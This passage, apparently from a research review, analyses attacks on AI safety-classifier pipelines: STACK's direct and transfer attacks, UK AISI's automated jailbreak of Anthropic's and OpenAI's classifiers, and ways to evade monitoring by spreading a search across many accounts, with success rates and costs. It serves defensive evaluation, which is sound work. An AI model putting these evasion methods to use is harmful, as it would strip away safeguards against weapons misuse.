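| Gemma 2, few-shot | 0% | 0% | 0% |

WildGuard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open classifiers trained for moderation. Gemma 2, given a few examples, beat all of them, even though Google made ShieldGemma by training the same Gemma 2 model.

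ClearHarm was harder for attackers than StrongREJECT only behind good classifiers, although Hollinsworth and colleagues describe it as the harder of the two. With no classifiers, PAP succeeded on 65% of the StrongREJECT requests and 99% of the ClearHarm ones. It also did better on ClearHarm behind WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard. A good classifier probably recognises openly dangerous requests, like those in ClearHarm, more easily. The zeros in the last row are almost entirely due to the classifiers, since Qwen3-14B hardly resisted PAP or ReNeLLM on its own.

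If the team used all 179 requests, a score of zero means that PAP's true success rate on requests like these is probably below about 2%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. It is much weaker evidence about other attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the strength of such evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds on one trial if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is safe. After n independent trials without a success, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

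[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failure cuts the odds that the pipeline is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, no number of failures changes the odds. PAP is close to the equal case if "unsafe" means vulnerable to an attack designed for pipelines, because it would fail against a pipeline that resists such attacks and it also failed against this one, which was vulnerable to them.

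### Both routes against the same target

In the direct attack, the only feedback from the target was its verdicts and which component had blocked each attempt. Users of some commercial services can also see which component blocked an attempt. The attack searched for text that made a classifier let through as many harmful requests or answers as possible. The most successful version obtained harmful answers to 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

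For the transfer attack, the team built a surrogate pipeline. Its classifiers used Qwen3, a different model family from Gemma, with much simpler instructions and no worked examples. The team could see the surrogate's scores and searched for an attack that lowered them. The resulting attack succeeded on 33% of the requests when the team tried it on the target.

| | Direct attack | Transfer attack |
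|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the search | The target's verdicts, and which component blocked | The surrogate's scores |
| Searches | 80 | 20 |
| H100 processor time | 507 hours | 15 hours |
| Choice of final version | Best of four on the whole pipeline | Best on the target's separate classifiers |
| Success on ClearHarm | 71% | 33% |
| 95% confidence interval | 64% to 77% | 26% to 40% |

The intervals use Wilson's method for proportions and treat the 179 requests as independent.

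Transfer worked better here than from DeBERTa to Llama Guard 3 in Leong's tests, and any of three things could explain the difference. The STACK surrogate was probably more like its target, since both were general chat models answering much the same question. The search had to find text that worked across many requests, which makes that text less likely to exploit an oddity of one classifier on one request. The team also kept only the candidates that transferred best.

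Only the part of the attack aimed at the classifiers had to transfer. Both attacks used PAP to get the guarded model to answer, and PAP needs no surrogate because it doesn't adapt to its target. The 33% figure is therefore not evidence of how well attacks transfer between guarded models. Neither attack would work in this form on a guarded model that resists PAP, as Claude Opus 4 did in the team's test.

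### How much the gap shows

Both figures come from the same requests, the same judge and the same 40 tries per request, so comparing them avoids the worst mismatches that Chouldechova and colleagues found in published comparisons. They also warn that unnatural text can make a model give strange answers, which a judge may wrongly count as successes. Both STACK attacks added such text, so this problem should affect the gap between them less than it affects a comparison with PAP alone.

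The gap between the direct and transfer attacks is 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 48, which is too large to be explained by which requests ClearHarm happens to contain. The requests are probably not fully independent, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them all in one conversation and an attack that works on one request about chemical weapons is likely to work on others. But even if the 179 requests were only as informative as 60 independent ones, the intervals would be 59% to 81% for the direct attack and 22% to 46% for the transfer attack, which still do not overlap.

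These intervals don't include variation between runs. The team ran four promising versions of the direct attack through the whole pipeline, and their success varied even though each part had worked well separately. The 71% is the best version's result. An attacker could also test several versions and keep the best, so the figure fairly measures what the whole search achieved, but not how well a typical version works. Some of the best version's lead may be luck, because the team apparently chose it using the same requests that produced the reported figure. If all four versions were equally good, choosing the highest score would inflate the result by up to about 3.5 points on average.

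The direct attack also ran four times as many searches, and each took about eight times as long. Searches on the surrogate were faster because they needed fewer steps, used classifiers with shorter instructions, and did not have to wait for the guarded model to write answers. In 507 hours, the transfer attack could have run over 30 times as many searches as it did. The extra candidates would probably have helped, but the RAILS results suggest the gain might have been limited, since the texts that worked best on the surrogate were not the ones that transferred best.

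The difference in processor time is misleading for an outsider, because much of the 507 hours went on running the target. The developer of a closed system would run the target, and the attacker would pay for queries instead. McKenzie and colleagues do not report how many queries the direct attack made, but the length of the searches and the number of texts tested at each step imply roughly 12 million, about 18 times as many as UK AISI used against Anthropic's classifiers. At UK AISI's cost per query, the attack would cost about $6,000 rather than the estimated $1,000, and the developer would very probably notice so many harmful requests. The $30 estimate for the transfer attack is more realistic, because an attacker would run the surrogate on their own machines.

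However, the transfer attack relied partly on access to the target. To save time, the team used the target's separate classifiers to choose among ten candidates for each. An outsider who could query only the whole pipeline would have to test the candidates in pairs. Testing all 100 pairs on ten requests, with 40 tries per request, would take 40,000 queries. That is still few compared with the direct attack, but far more than the 40 per request that McKenzie and colleagues count. An attacker who could not test at all would have to choose a pair blindly, and the paper gives no success rate for an average pair. The abstract therefore overstates the 33% result by presenting it as initial evidence that someone can design an attack with no access to the target.

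The team ran more searches for the direct attack than for the one on the stand-in pipeline, and they did not test the direct attack without information about which component had blocked an attempt. The experiment therefore can't separate the advantage of working on the real classifiers from the advantages of better feedback and more searches.

The 71% figure also understates how badly the classifiers did. The text that fools them distracts the guarded model, which then gives worse answers, so STACK did worse than PAP when the team removed the classifiers. But the best version of STACK did nearly as well with the classifiers as without them, which suggests that most of its failures came from the distracted model and that the classifiers caught relatively little. The team thinks a future version could distract the model less. They also tried the direct attack on StrongREJECT and on pipelines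 with three other guarded models, and it succeeded on more than 30% of requests in every case.

### Differences from commercial systems

The output classifier in these experiments read each answer only after the guarded model had finished it. Some commercial classifiers, including Anthropic's first system, read the answer as the model produces it. McKenzie and colleagues say that their transfer attack would fail against such a classifier, because it would see the harmful content before the text meant to mislead it. They tried to fix this weakness but could not get the new version to transfer well. STACK therefore doesn't show that a transfer attack can get past a pipeline of that kind. The direct attack might still work, but the team didn't test that either. One drawback of checking answers as they appear is that a user may see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops the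 rest.

The output classifier also never saw the user's request. The team withheld it so that text written to fool the input classifier could not fool the output classifier as well. Anthropic's later system judges answers in the context of the conversation. This gives the classifier more information but also exposes it to more text that the attacker controls. STACK offers no evidence on which effect is larger.

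*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a summary for a wider audience, adds that companies probably use larger models than the study did and may train classifiers on large amounts of generated data, as Anthropic does. The tests also used only English. These differences could make a commercial pipeline either harder or easier to attack than the one in the study, but larger and better-trained classifiers would most likely make it harder. The study's pipeline had a 15% refusal rate, and a commercial service would have to use looser thresholds, which would make it easier to attack. It's unclear how much this would have helped the attacks. In one example from the paper, the direct attack lowered the input classifier's score from 0.9998 to 0.014 and the output classifier's from 0.996 to 0.002, so both scores were already well below the thresholds. The team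 also found vulnerabilities in two commercial systems by attacking each system's components separately, although not with exactly the same methods.

The judge, GPT-4o, checked only whether the answers were specific and convincing, not whether they were correct. A 14-billion-parameter model can answer a question about weapons confidently and in detail and still be wrong, so the 71% is a more reliable measure of how often the safeguards failed than of how much help an attacker would get.

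### Recommendations and the evidence for them

The experiments directly support one piece of advice in the summary, to test layered systems with attacks designed for them. A developer who had tried only the three standard attacks on this pipeline would have recorded no successes and missed the vulnerability. McKenzie and colleagues also recommend four changes to the systems themselves, but they argue for these changes without testing them.

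To hinder the direct attack, the STACK paper advises developers to make every refusal look alike, for instance by having the guarded model write the refusal when a classifier blocks something. An attack in stages depends on knowing when each stage is complete. If an attacker's text gets past the input classifier but the output classifier blocks the answer with an identical refusal, the attacker can't tell that anything has improved. The summary calls this information critical to STACK's success, and the paper claims that hiding it would prevent the direct attack. The reasoning is plausible, but only a run without the information could show whether the success rate would drop to zero or just decrease. Hiding the information wouldn't affect the search on a surrogate, which never used it.

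Identical messages do little good if their timing differs, so McKenzie and colleagues also want every request to go through all the stages. For ordinary traffic, this should add little computation. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Perez and Sharma report, at most one request in 2,000 would need processing that an early stop would have avoided. This is harder for a system with a lightweight first classifier and a slower second one, like Anthropic's later system, because a longer wait could reveal that the first classifier had flagged the request. Hiding the delay would mean running the slower classifier on every request or making all users wait.

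McKenzie and colleagues consider transfer attacks harder to prevent. They advise developers not to release the classifiers they deploy, or close relatives of them, as open-weight models or public moderation services. A close relative would make a better surrogate, and a moderation service lets an attacker test one component by itself. STACK used only one surrogate, so its results don't measure how much closeness matters. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that GCG attacks prepared on a model's own parent transferred better than attacks prepared on unrelated models. Withholding relatives is unlikely to be enough, however, because the STACK attack succeeded on a third of the requests even though its surrogate came from a different model family.

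The team also recommends training classifiers on proprietary data, or starting from a model that nobody outside the company has, so that their weaknesses differ from those of any model an attacker can obtain. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which models share errors because they learn the same patterns from similar data. But the Gemma 2 classifiers had no special training, so the 33% comes from a pipeline without this protection, and the experiment doesn't show how much the protection would help. Special training also doesn't guarantee a strong classifier. In the same study, the classifiers that developers had trained for moderation were easier to get past than Gemma 2 given a few examples.

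## Direct search against deployed classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect commercial models, which makes them a more realistic target than the pipeline in the STACK experiment.

### How Anthropic built and tested them

The name refers to a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful writes example questions and answers for each category. Perez and Sharma's team adds translations, paraphrases and versions disguised with known jailbreak methods, mixes in harmless text, and trains the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, the team can change the rules and generate new examples.

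The first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That rise, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

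Anthropic also ran two trials that offered people money to break the system. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. None found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. One report seemed to succeed only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

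The 3,700 hours of testing that UK AISI cites come from the later trial, a public demonstration in February 2025. Perez and Sharma's team challenged anyone to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people tried, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

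Real attackers would have had a harder time than these volunteers. The demonstration graded each answer automatically, while someone trying to make a weapon can't easily tell whether a detailed answer is correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those users found.

### The 2026 successor

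Some attackers got past the first system by having the model disguise its answers, so that they looked harmful only to someone who had also read the request. The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, counters this by judging each answer together with the request. Its first stage is a small linear classifier, called a probe, which passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

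z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is a score before its conversion into a probability.

The probe computes a weighted sum, like the classifier in the earlier linear example, but its inputs are the guarded model's internal numbers instead of the text. The model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1%. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. An outsider trying to copy the probe would not have its inputs. They could still look for text that fools a similar probe on an open model, but the published tests do not show how often such text would also fool the original.

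Perez and Sharma used paid attackers to compare four versions of the system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Cost relative to the first version | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
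| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the robustness gain is less certain because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. Even if the first and last versions were equally vulnerable, their 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably for the last version about 15% of the time. The team also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between trials.

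The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the version of the first system in this comparison refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final version. For the version before it, no paid attacker found one that matched an unguarded model's level of detail on every question, but experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. A failure by paid attackers is therefore limited evidence about what a determined expert could do.

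### UK AISI's automated attack

UK AISI's researchers had already fully automated such an attack. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) tested it on the November 2025 versions of the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Using only the classifier's verdicts, the attack produced text that, placed before a harmful biology question, usually stopped the classifier from flagging it. The researchers withheld the text and some details of the method.

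| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with further prompting | 68% | not reported |

These percentages are average scores based on how many of the technical details on a checklist each answer contains, not attack success rates. The questions were new to the attack. The averages leave out attempts that returned no text. If half of the attempts had returned nothing, counting them as zero would lower the 68% to 34%. UK AISI's summary for a wider audience gives the same averages without mentioning this exclusion. The exclusion doesn't affect the best score within 50 queries, which is closer to what a patient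 attacker could obtain, but an attacker without the checklist might not recognize the best answer.

The two columns do not show which company's classifier is stronger, because Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system and UK AISI wrote different ones for GPT-5.

The researchers also attacked a simple classifier they built by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, which took 25,000 to 30,000 queries. The deployed classifiers took more than 20 times as many, which gives some idea of what special training achieves. Their extra strength lengthened the search but did not prevent it, and the longer search was still cheap at well under a tenth of a cent per query.

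The attack on Anthropic's classifiers used over three times as many queries as all the human testing of the final version of their successor. The totals are not equivalent, because people choose their attempts more cleverly than an automated search does.

### Conditions of the attack

The $330 covers the queries but not the labour. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who might struggle to do the same. That protection would weaken if a skilled group shared a finished jailbreak, since using one takes much less skill than developing it.

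UK AISI also had advantages that most attackers lack. Its accounts were exempt from bans, and it had experience with the system because Anthropic had let it and its American counterpart, CAISI, test several versions on earlier models before release.

The automated search targeted only the classifiers. To stop the guarded model from refusing, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that people had found. They consider this the easier part, because human attackers routinely get past a model's own safety training but struggle with separate classifiers. The combined attack therefore gets through both safeguards, but it was only partly automated.

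Both companies confirmed the main claims. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, and that this one would have met its bug bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it knew of no earlier automated attack that beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack. UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Each company reproduced it and developed measures against it, but UK AISI gives no figures for how well those measures work.

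Anthropic's early experiments produced some tentative ideas for defence. Probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text, and training on successful attack texts may help a classifier detect new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may also help, even if each is vulnerable alone, presumably because the attacker can't tell whether a change in the text or a change of classifier caused a different verdict. Davies and colleagues did not test their attack on classifiers whose verdicts vary much at random.

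The attack probably never ran against the probe in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. Perez and Sharma began running that version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic on 1 December 2025, four days after the date that UK AISI gives for its target. Even then, it was a shadow deployment, which assessed real conversations without affecting which ones were blocked.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) provides a later test. It applied several jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then checked the exchanges with the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed. UK AISI's attack evaded that classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, so the classifier caught at most two of the 25 exchanges for any model. This suggests that the companies' measures had not removed the weakness in the classifier itself,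 though they may work in other ways, such as by detecting the search.

The attack also reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. Perez and Sharma had found much larger losses from two other jailbreaks. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. These results give developers little reason to expect that any text strange enough to fool a good classifier will also confuse the guarded model, as the STACK text did.

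### Attacks with other sources of feedback

Davies and colleagues knew of no transfer attack that had produced a universal jailbreak against either system on the biological requests it was meant to block. This is limited evidence against transfer, because very few of the earlier attacks they discuss targeted classifiers. STACK did, but its transfer attack was tested only on the team's own pipeline. Lian and colleagues' partial success on GPT-5 is consistent with Davies and colleagues' statement, since it involved general harmful requests and a Microsoft filter.

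Later results leave the question open. The May study tested UK AISI's direct attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) searched for universal jailbreaks both at random and by combining techniques with expert guidance. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. Both searches found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

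The safeguards on the last two models are evidently harder to break with these methods, but a stronger search might still succeed, as UK AISI's did against the GPT-4.1-nano classifier after random search failed. Neither of the leaderboard's searches tests transfer from a surrogate.

Earlier direct attacks usually had more feedback. Davies and colleagues list *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase and colleagues, 2024) among the attacks that use scores. Others, such as *Asking for Directions* (2025), use the target's written replies. STACK's direct attack used neither, but Davies and colleagues say that methods of its kind need some harmful requests to get through at the start. The deployed classifiers block most relevant requests, so such a method searches almost at random. UK AISI's attack overcame this problem.

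### Monitoring across many requests

UK AISI argues for batch-level monitoring on the grounds that a direct search triggers the classifier very often before it succeeds. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Perez and Sharma report, 660,000 ordinary requests would produce about 330 refusals. UK AISI doesn't say how many of its queries the classifiers flagged, but if they flagged one in ten, the total would be 66,000, about 200 times as many. The researchers recommend combining immediate checks with later analysis of traffic, and designing the system to stay secure even when some checks fail. They did not test a batch-level monitor.

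Researchers have tried related defences on other classifiers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes systems that look for an account sending many similar queries, compare each query with a database of past ones, or count how often an account's queries fall near the classifier's boundary. Innocent queries, such as successive images from a security camera, can also be similar. A known attack gets past one of the database systems.

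An attacker could also divide the search among many accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied this tactic for copying a model rather than jailbreaking it. The study added simulated groups of 50 accounts to records of real chats. When a group sent prompts from a narrow dataset, monitors that judged each account separately caught it in at most 1% of weeks. A monitor that compared accounts caught such groups in 86% to 100% of weeks in a final test on new data, with false alarms in about 2%.

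However, those groups made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in view. When a group's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable detector that caught such groups reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. On a commercial service with 100,000 accounts, a group of 50 would make up 0.05%.

Khilar also derives a detection limit that holds for any monitor. Suppose a group of ordinary users sends queries in exactly the same pattern as the attackers in a share π of weeks, and the developer accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. The monitor can then catch the attackers in at most a share α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and π is 10%, the limit is one week in ten. Customers who test a model from several accounts are a practical example, because they set off Khilar's monitor about as often as people copying the model did.

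This limit probably matters less when the target is a safety classifier. Someone copying a model can send harmless questions, but someone searching for a jailbreak with UK AISI's method has to trigger the classifier repeatedly. Safety researchers might do that with questions about biological weapons, but few groups of ordinary users would, which keeps π small. Khilar did not test a jailbreak search.

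A monitor also has to work quickly. Khilar's monitor assesses traffic a week at a time, while UK AISI dates its GPT-5 target to 6–7 November, which suggests that the whole search took about two days. A weekly check could come too late to stop a search that fast. The developer might still find the jailbreak in its records and block it, but an attacker with working accounts could run the search again to find another.

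## Transfer and direct attack compared

UK AISI's direct search took hundreds of thousands of queries, while the transfer attack in the STACK experiment needed 40 for each request. These figures can't be compared directly because the two attacks had different targets and the researchers measured success differently. The table lists the main cases. Results can be compared between rows with the same letter, which share a target, a set of requests and a judge. A dash marks a row that can't be compared with any other.

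| Set | Study and target | Attack built on | Feedback during the search | Queries to the target and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | McKenzie and colleagues: Qwen3-14B behind Gemma 2 classifiers | The target | Verdicts, and which component blocked | Roughly 12 million queries (an estimate); 507 processor hours | Harmful answers to 71% of requests |
| A | The same | Qwen3 classifiers | The surrogate's scores | 40 queries per request, plus checks on the target's separate classifiers; 15 processor hours | Harmful answers to 33% |
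| B | Tan and colleagues: fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models | The target | The target's gradients | Needs the target's weights | Harmful answers to 50% |
| B | The same | The target's parent model | The parent's gradients | Needs only the parent's weights | Harmful answers to 22% |
| C | Noirot Ferrand and colleagues: Llama 2 | The target | The target's gradients | Needs the target's weights | No refusal for 22% |
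| C | The same | Half of the target | Gradients of that half | Needs the target's weights; about half the running time | No refusal for 70% |
| – | Nurlanov and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | The surrogates' probabilities and answers | Up to 20 queries per request | Harmful answers to 22% |
| – | Lian and colleagues: GPT-5 behind a Microsoft filter | Vicuna 7B | The surrogate's outputs | Final attempts, and trials of four settings | Harmful answers to 19% |
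| – | Davies and colleagues: classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The target | Verdicts | About 660,000 queries; $330 | Average checklist score of 25.5% |
| – | Davies and colleagues: GPT-5's input classifier | The target | Verdicts | About 800,000 queries; $210 | Average checklist score of 75.6% |

The figures in set B are averages for GCG over the eight parent models.

### What the matched pairs show

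In sets A and B, the direct attack succeeded a little over twice as often as the transfer attack. The similar ratios are probably a coincidence, because the setups differed. Tan and colleagues used each target's own parent as the surrogate, which is much more closely related to the target than Qwen3 is to Gemma 2, and their direct attack used the target's weights. Both results suggest that an attacker who works on a surrogate loses a large part of the successes a direct attack would achieve, but far from all of them.

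Set C goes the other way, probably because the two attacks on Llama 2 optimized different quantities.

Only STACK gave the direct attacker something like an outsider's access. The direct attack took about 34 times as much computing as the transfer attack. McKenzie and colleagues spent 436 of the direct attack's 507 hours on the output classifier, which an outsider can reach only by first getting the guarded model to write an answer. On the surrogate, they could give the output classifier ready-made answers, and that part of the search took ten hours. The arrangement of the pipeline therefore made the direct attack need more computing but didn't stop it.

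The two searches also differed in ways unrelated to access. The team optimized the direct attack on requests already rewritten by PAP, as in the final test, but optimized the transfer attack on a different collection. The searches also had different length limits and starting texts, and the team admits that it did not think the starting texts through. These differences could explain some of the 38-point gap, so "about twice as often" describes one experiment and may not hold for other systems.

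### How account closures change the cost

UK AISI's query fees would be trivial for most attackers. But its accounts were exempt from bans, and an attacker who loses accounts along the way has a second cost to pay. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the total as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the basic cost of each, Q_flagged the number that the classifier flags, and c_flagged the extra cost of a flag. They argue that c_flagged is usually far larger than c₀, since flags lead to restrictions and closed accounts.

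If the classifier flags a share s of the queries and the developer closes an account after k flags, a search of Q_total queries uses up Q_total × s / k accounts. For example, if half of UK AISI's 660,000 queries were flagged and each account closed after 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts, each lasting about 200 queries. The flag rate and the closure threshold in this example are assumed, not measured, and the number of accounts depends heavily on both.

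| Share of queries flagged | Closure after 10 flags | After 100 flags | After 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 660 accounts | 66 | 7 |
| 10% | 6,600 | 660 | 66 |
| 50% | 33,000 | 3,300 | 330 |
| 90% | 59,400 | 5,940 | 594 |

There is some reason to expect a high share of flagged queries. An attacker learns most from a yes-or-no verdict when both answers are equally likely, so an efficient search should be flagged often. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing verdict-only attacks on an image classifier, 50% to 84% of the queries counted as flagged. This is weak evidence about text, but it suggests the 1% row is optimistic for the attacker.

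If the search takes 3,300 accounts, paying ten cents for each would double its cost. At $10 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, or 100 times the query fees. A well-funded group could still afford that, though opening thousands of accounts unnoticed may be harder than paying for them. If the developer links accounts and closes them together, the attacker would need even more of them.

The form of the rule matters as well as its strictness. OpenAI usually allows a seven-day warning period, so a search that took about two days might need only one account, however many flags it triggered. UK AISI's search against GPT-5 seems to have taken about that long. OpenAI can act against suspicious users sooner, so this is the best case for the attacker.

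An attacker can also redesign the search to trigger fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues did this for several attacks on image classifiers, reducing flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 but usually increasing total queries. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, their version made 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original made 225, of which 172 were flagged. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as they report Meta does, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. For another group of attacks, the largest reductions in flags took at least 350 times as many queries, which only makes sense if avoiding flags matters far more than limiting queries. They did not test text classifiers.

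Account closures hinder transfer attacks much less. Debenedetti and colleagues call these attacks perfectly stealthy because preparing them requires no flagged queries, though a finished attack that fails on the target can still raise a flag. With STACK's 40 tries, an attacker interested in a single request can't reach the 100 flags that would close an account, while one who tried all 179 requests would use up at most 72 accounts. Choosing among 100 pairs of candidates by testing them on the whole pipeline would take 40,000 queries, and could use up as many as 400 accounts if every query were flagged. Transfer is therefore much less visible than direct attack when the attacker trusts the surrogate's ranking of candidates, but the difference is smaller when the attacker has to check that ranking.

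### Mixed attacks

An attacker can combine the two methods by starting on a surrogate and finishing on the target. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested this on image classifiers in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They built an adversarial image on several surrogates and tried it on the target. If it failed, they used it as the starting point for a direct search, which would normally start from the original photograph.

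The table gives their results with one of two search methods. The query counts are averages per successful image, including the queries spent on failures.

| Target | Transfer alone | Direct attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62.8% | 91.3%, 1,610 queries | 98.9%, 282 queries |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 92.9%, 1,203 queries | 98.2%, 276 queries |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 95.4%, 44,354 queries | 98.0%, 30,089 queries |
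| CIFAR-10, trained to resist attack | 10.1% | 64.3%, 2,632 queries | 65.3%, 2,532 queries |

On the first two targets, much of the reduction in queries came from images that transferred at once and needed no search. On ImageNet, hardly any images transferred, yet the mixed attack still used about a third fewer queries. An image that fails to transfer can still be closer to a successful attack than the original image was. A low transfer rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, at least when the attacker can keep querying the target.

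The saving in queries fell to only 3.8% on the CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attack. When Suya and colleagues switched to surrogates trained in a similar way to the target, the saving rose to 20.5% and the transfer rate rose from 10.1% to 40.7%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained might pick the wrong surrogates and gain almost nothing.

These classifiers returned full scores. Suya and colleagues expected mixed attacks to help even when the target returned less feedback, but they did not test this. They also considered using the surrogates' gradients to steer the search on the target, but dropped the idea after finding that those gradients were almost at right angles to the target's. Liu and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet.

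*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with surrogate gradients on language models. The attack uses an open model (Vicuna 7B) to suggest changes to a text and filter out the weak ones, then uses the target's word probabilities to choose which change to keep. The team compared it with a version that has no surrogate and makes changes at random. Both versions had up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, which the team treated as a closed model. When the answers were judged by hand, the attack with the surrogate had drawn harmful answers to 48% of the requests, and the random version to 26%.

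That difference is 11 requests, and a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 40 percentage points. The surrogate probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A first success cost $1.54 on average with the surrogate and $0.60 without it, although the requests that only the mixed attack could solve were presumably harder. Training the surrogate further on the target's responses gave a success rate of 42%, so there is no sign that this helped on Llama 2. On two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it raised the success rate by four and six points, or two and three requests.

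The experiment doesn't show how well texts made on Vicuna alone would have done, so it compares the mixed attack with direct attack but not with transfer. It also has limited relevance to current closed systems. Sitawarin and colleagues say the attack doesn't work on services that offer neither word probabilities nor a way for users to adjust them, and the Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide the probabilities.

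Some newer studies include simpler attacks that combine transfer and direct attack. For example, Zhang and colleagues ranked prompts with a trained surrogate and tested them on the original chat systems to see which worked.

STACK's transfer attack is also partly direct, because the team used the target's own classifiers to choose among candidate attacks. McKenzie and colleagues note that an outsider without that access would face a multi-armed bandit problem: dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown success rates.

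A mixed attack might matter most against a classifier that gives only verdicts and blocks nearly everything. Most direct methods get almost no useful feedback from such a classifier, and a transferred text that got even a few requests through would provide some. This is a guess based on how the searches work, and none of the experiments above tested it on a pipeline with separate classifiers.

### What a fair comparison would need

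A fair experiment would use one target for all three kinds of attack, with the same harmful requests, judge and number of final tries. The researchers would run the target themselves, as in STACK, so they could count every query and flag. The attacks would optimize the same quantity with the same search method as far as their feedback allows, since set C suggests how much a different objective can change the results.

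The main result would be a graph of success against the number of queries to the target. A pure transfer attack would start near the left edge and stay flat, because it uses no feedback from the target. A direct attack would start near zero and rise at some point. The number of queries at which the direct attack overtakes the transfer attack is more useful to a developer than either final percentage, because the developer can ask whether its monitoring would act before an attacker reached that number. If a mixed attack works, its curve would start at about the transfer attack's level and rise earlier than the direct attack's.

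A second graph should plot success against the number of flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own estimate of how much a flag hinders an attacker. The table of accounts above would then need only one assumption. Queries used to develop a reusable attack should also be reported separately from those used on each new request.

Surrogates should range from very similar to the target to very different from it. For a target like STACK's, a suitable series would be an exact copy of the Gemma 2 classifiers, the same model with other instructions, its relative ShieldGemma, a Qwen3 classifier, and a small model such as DeBERTa. No outsider would have the exact copy, but an attack developed on it would not be weakened by mismatch. Comparing that attack with the direct attack would therefore show how much scores help, and comparing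 it with attacks developed on the other surrogates would show how much mismatch hurts. STACK's two figures combine these effects. The series should also include a proxy trained on the target's verdicts, with its training queries included in the count.

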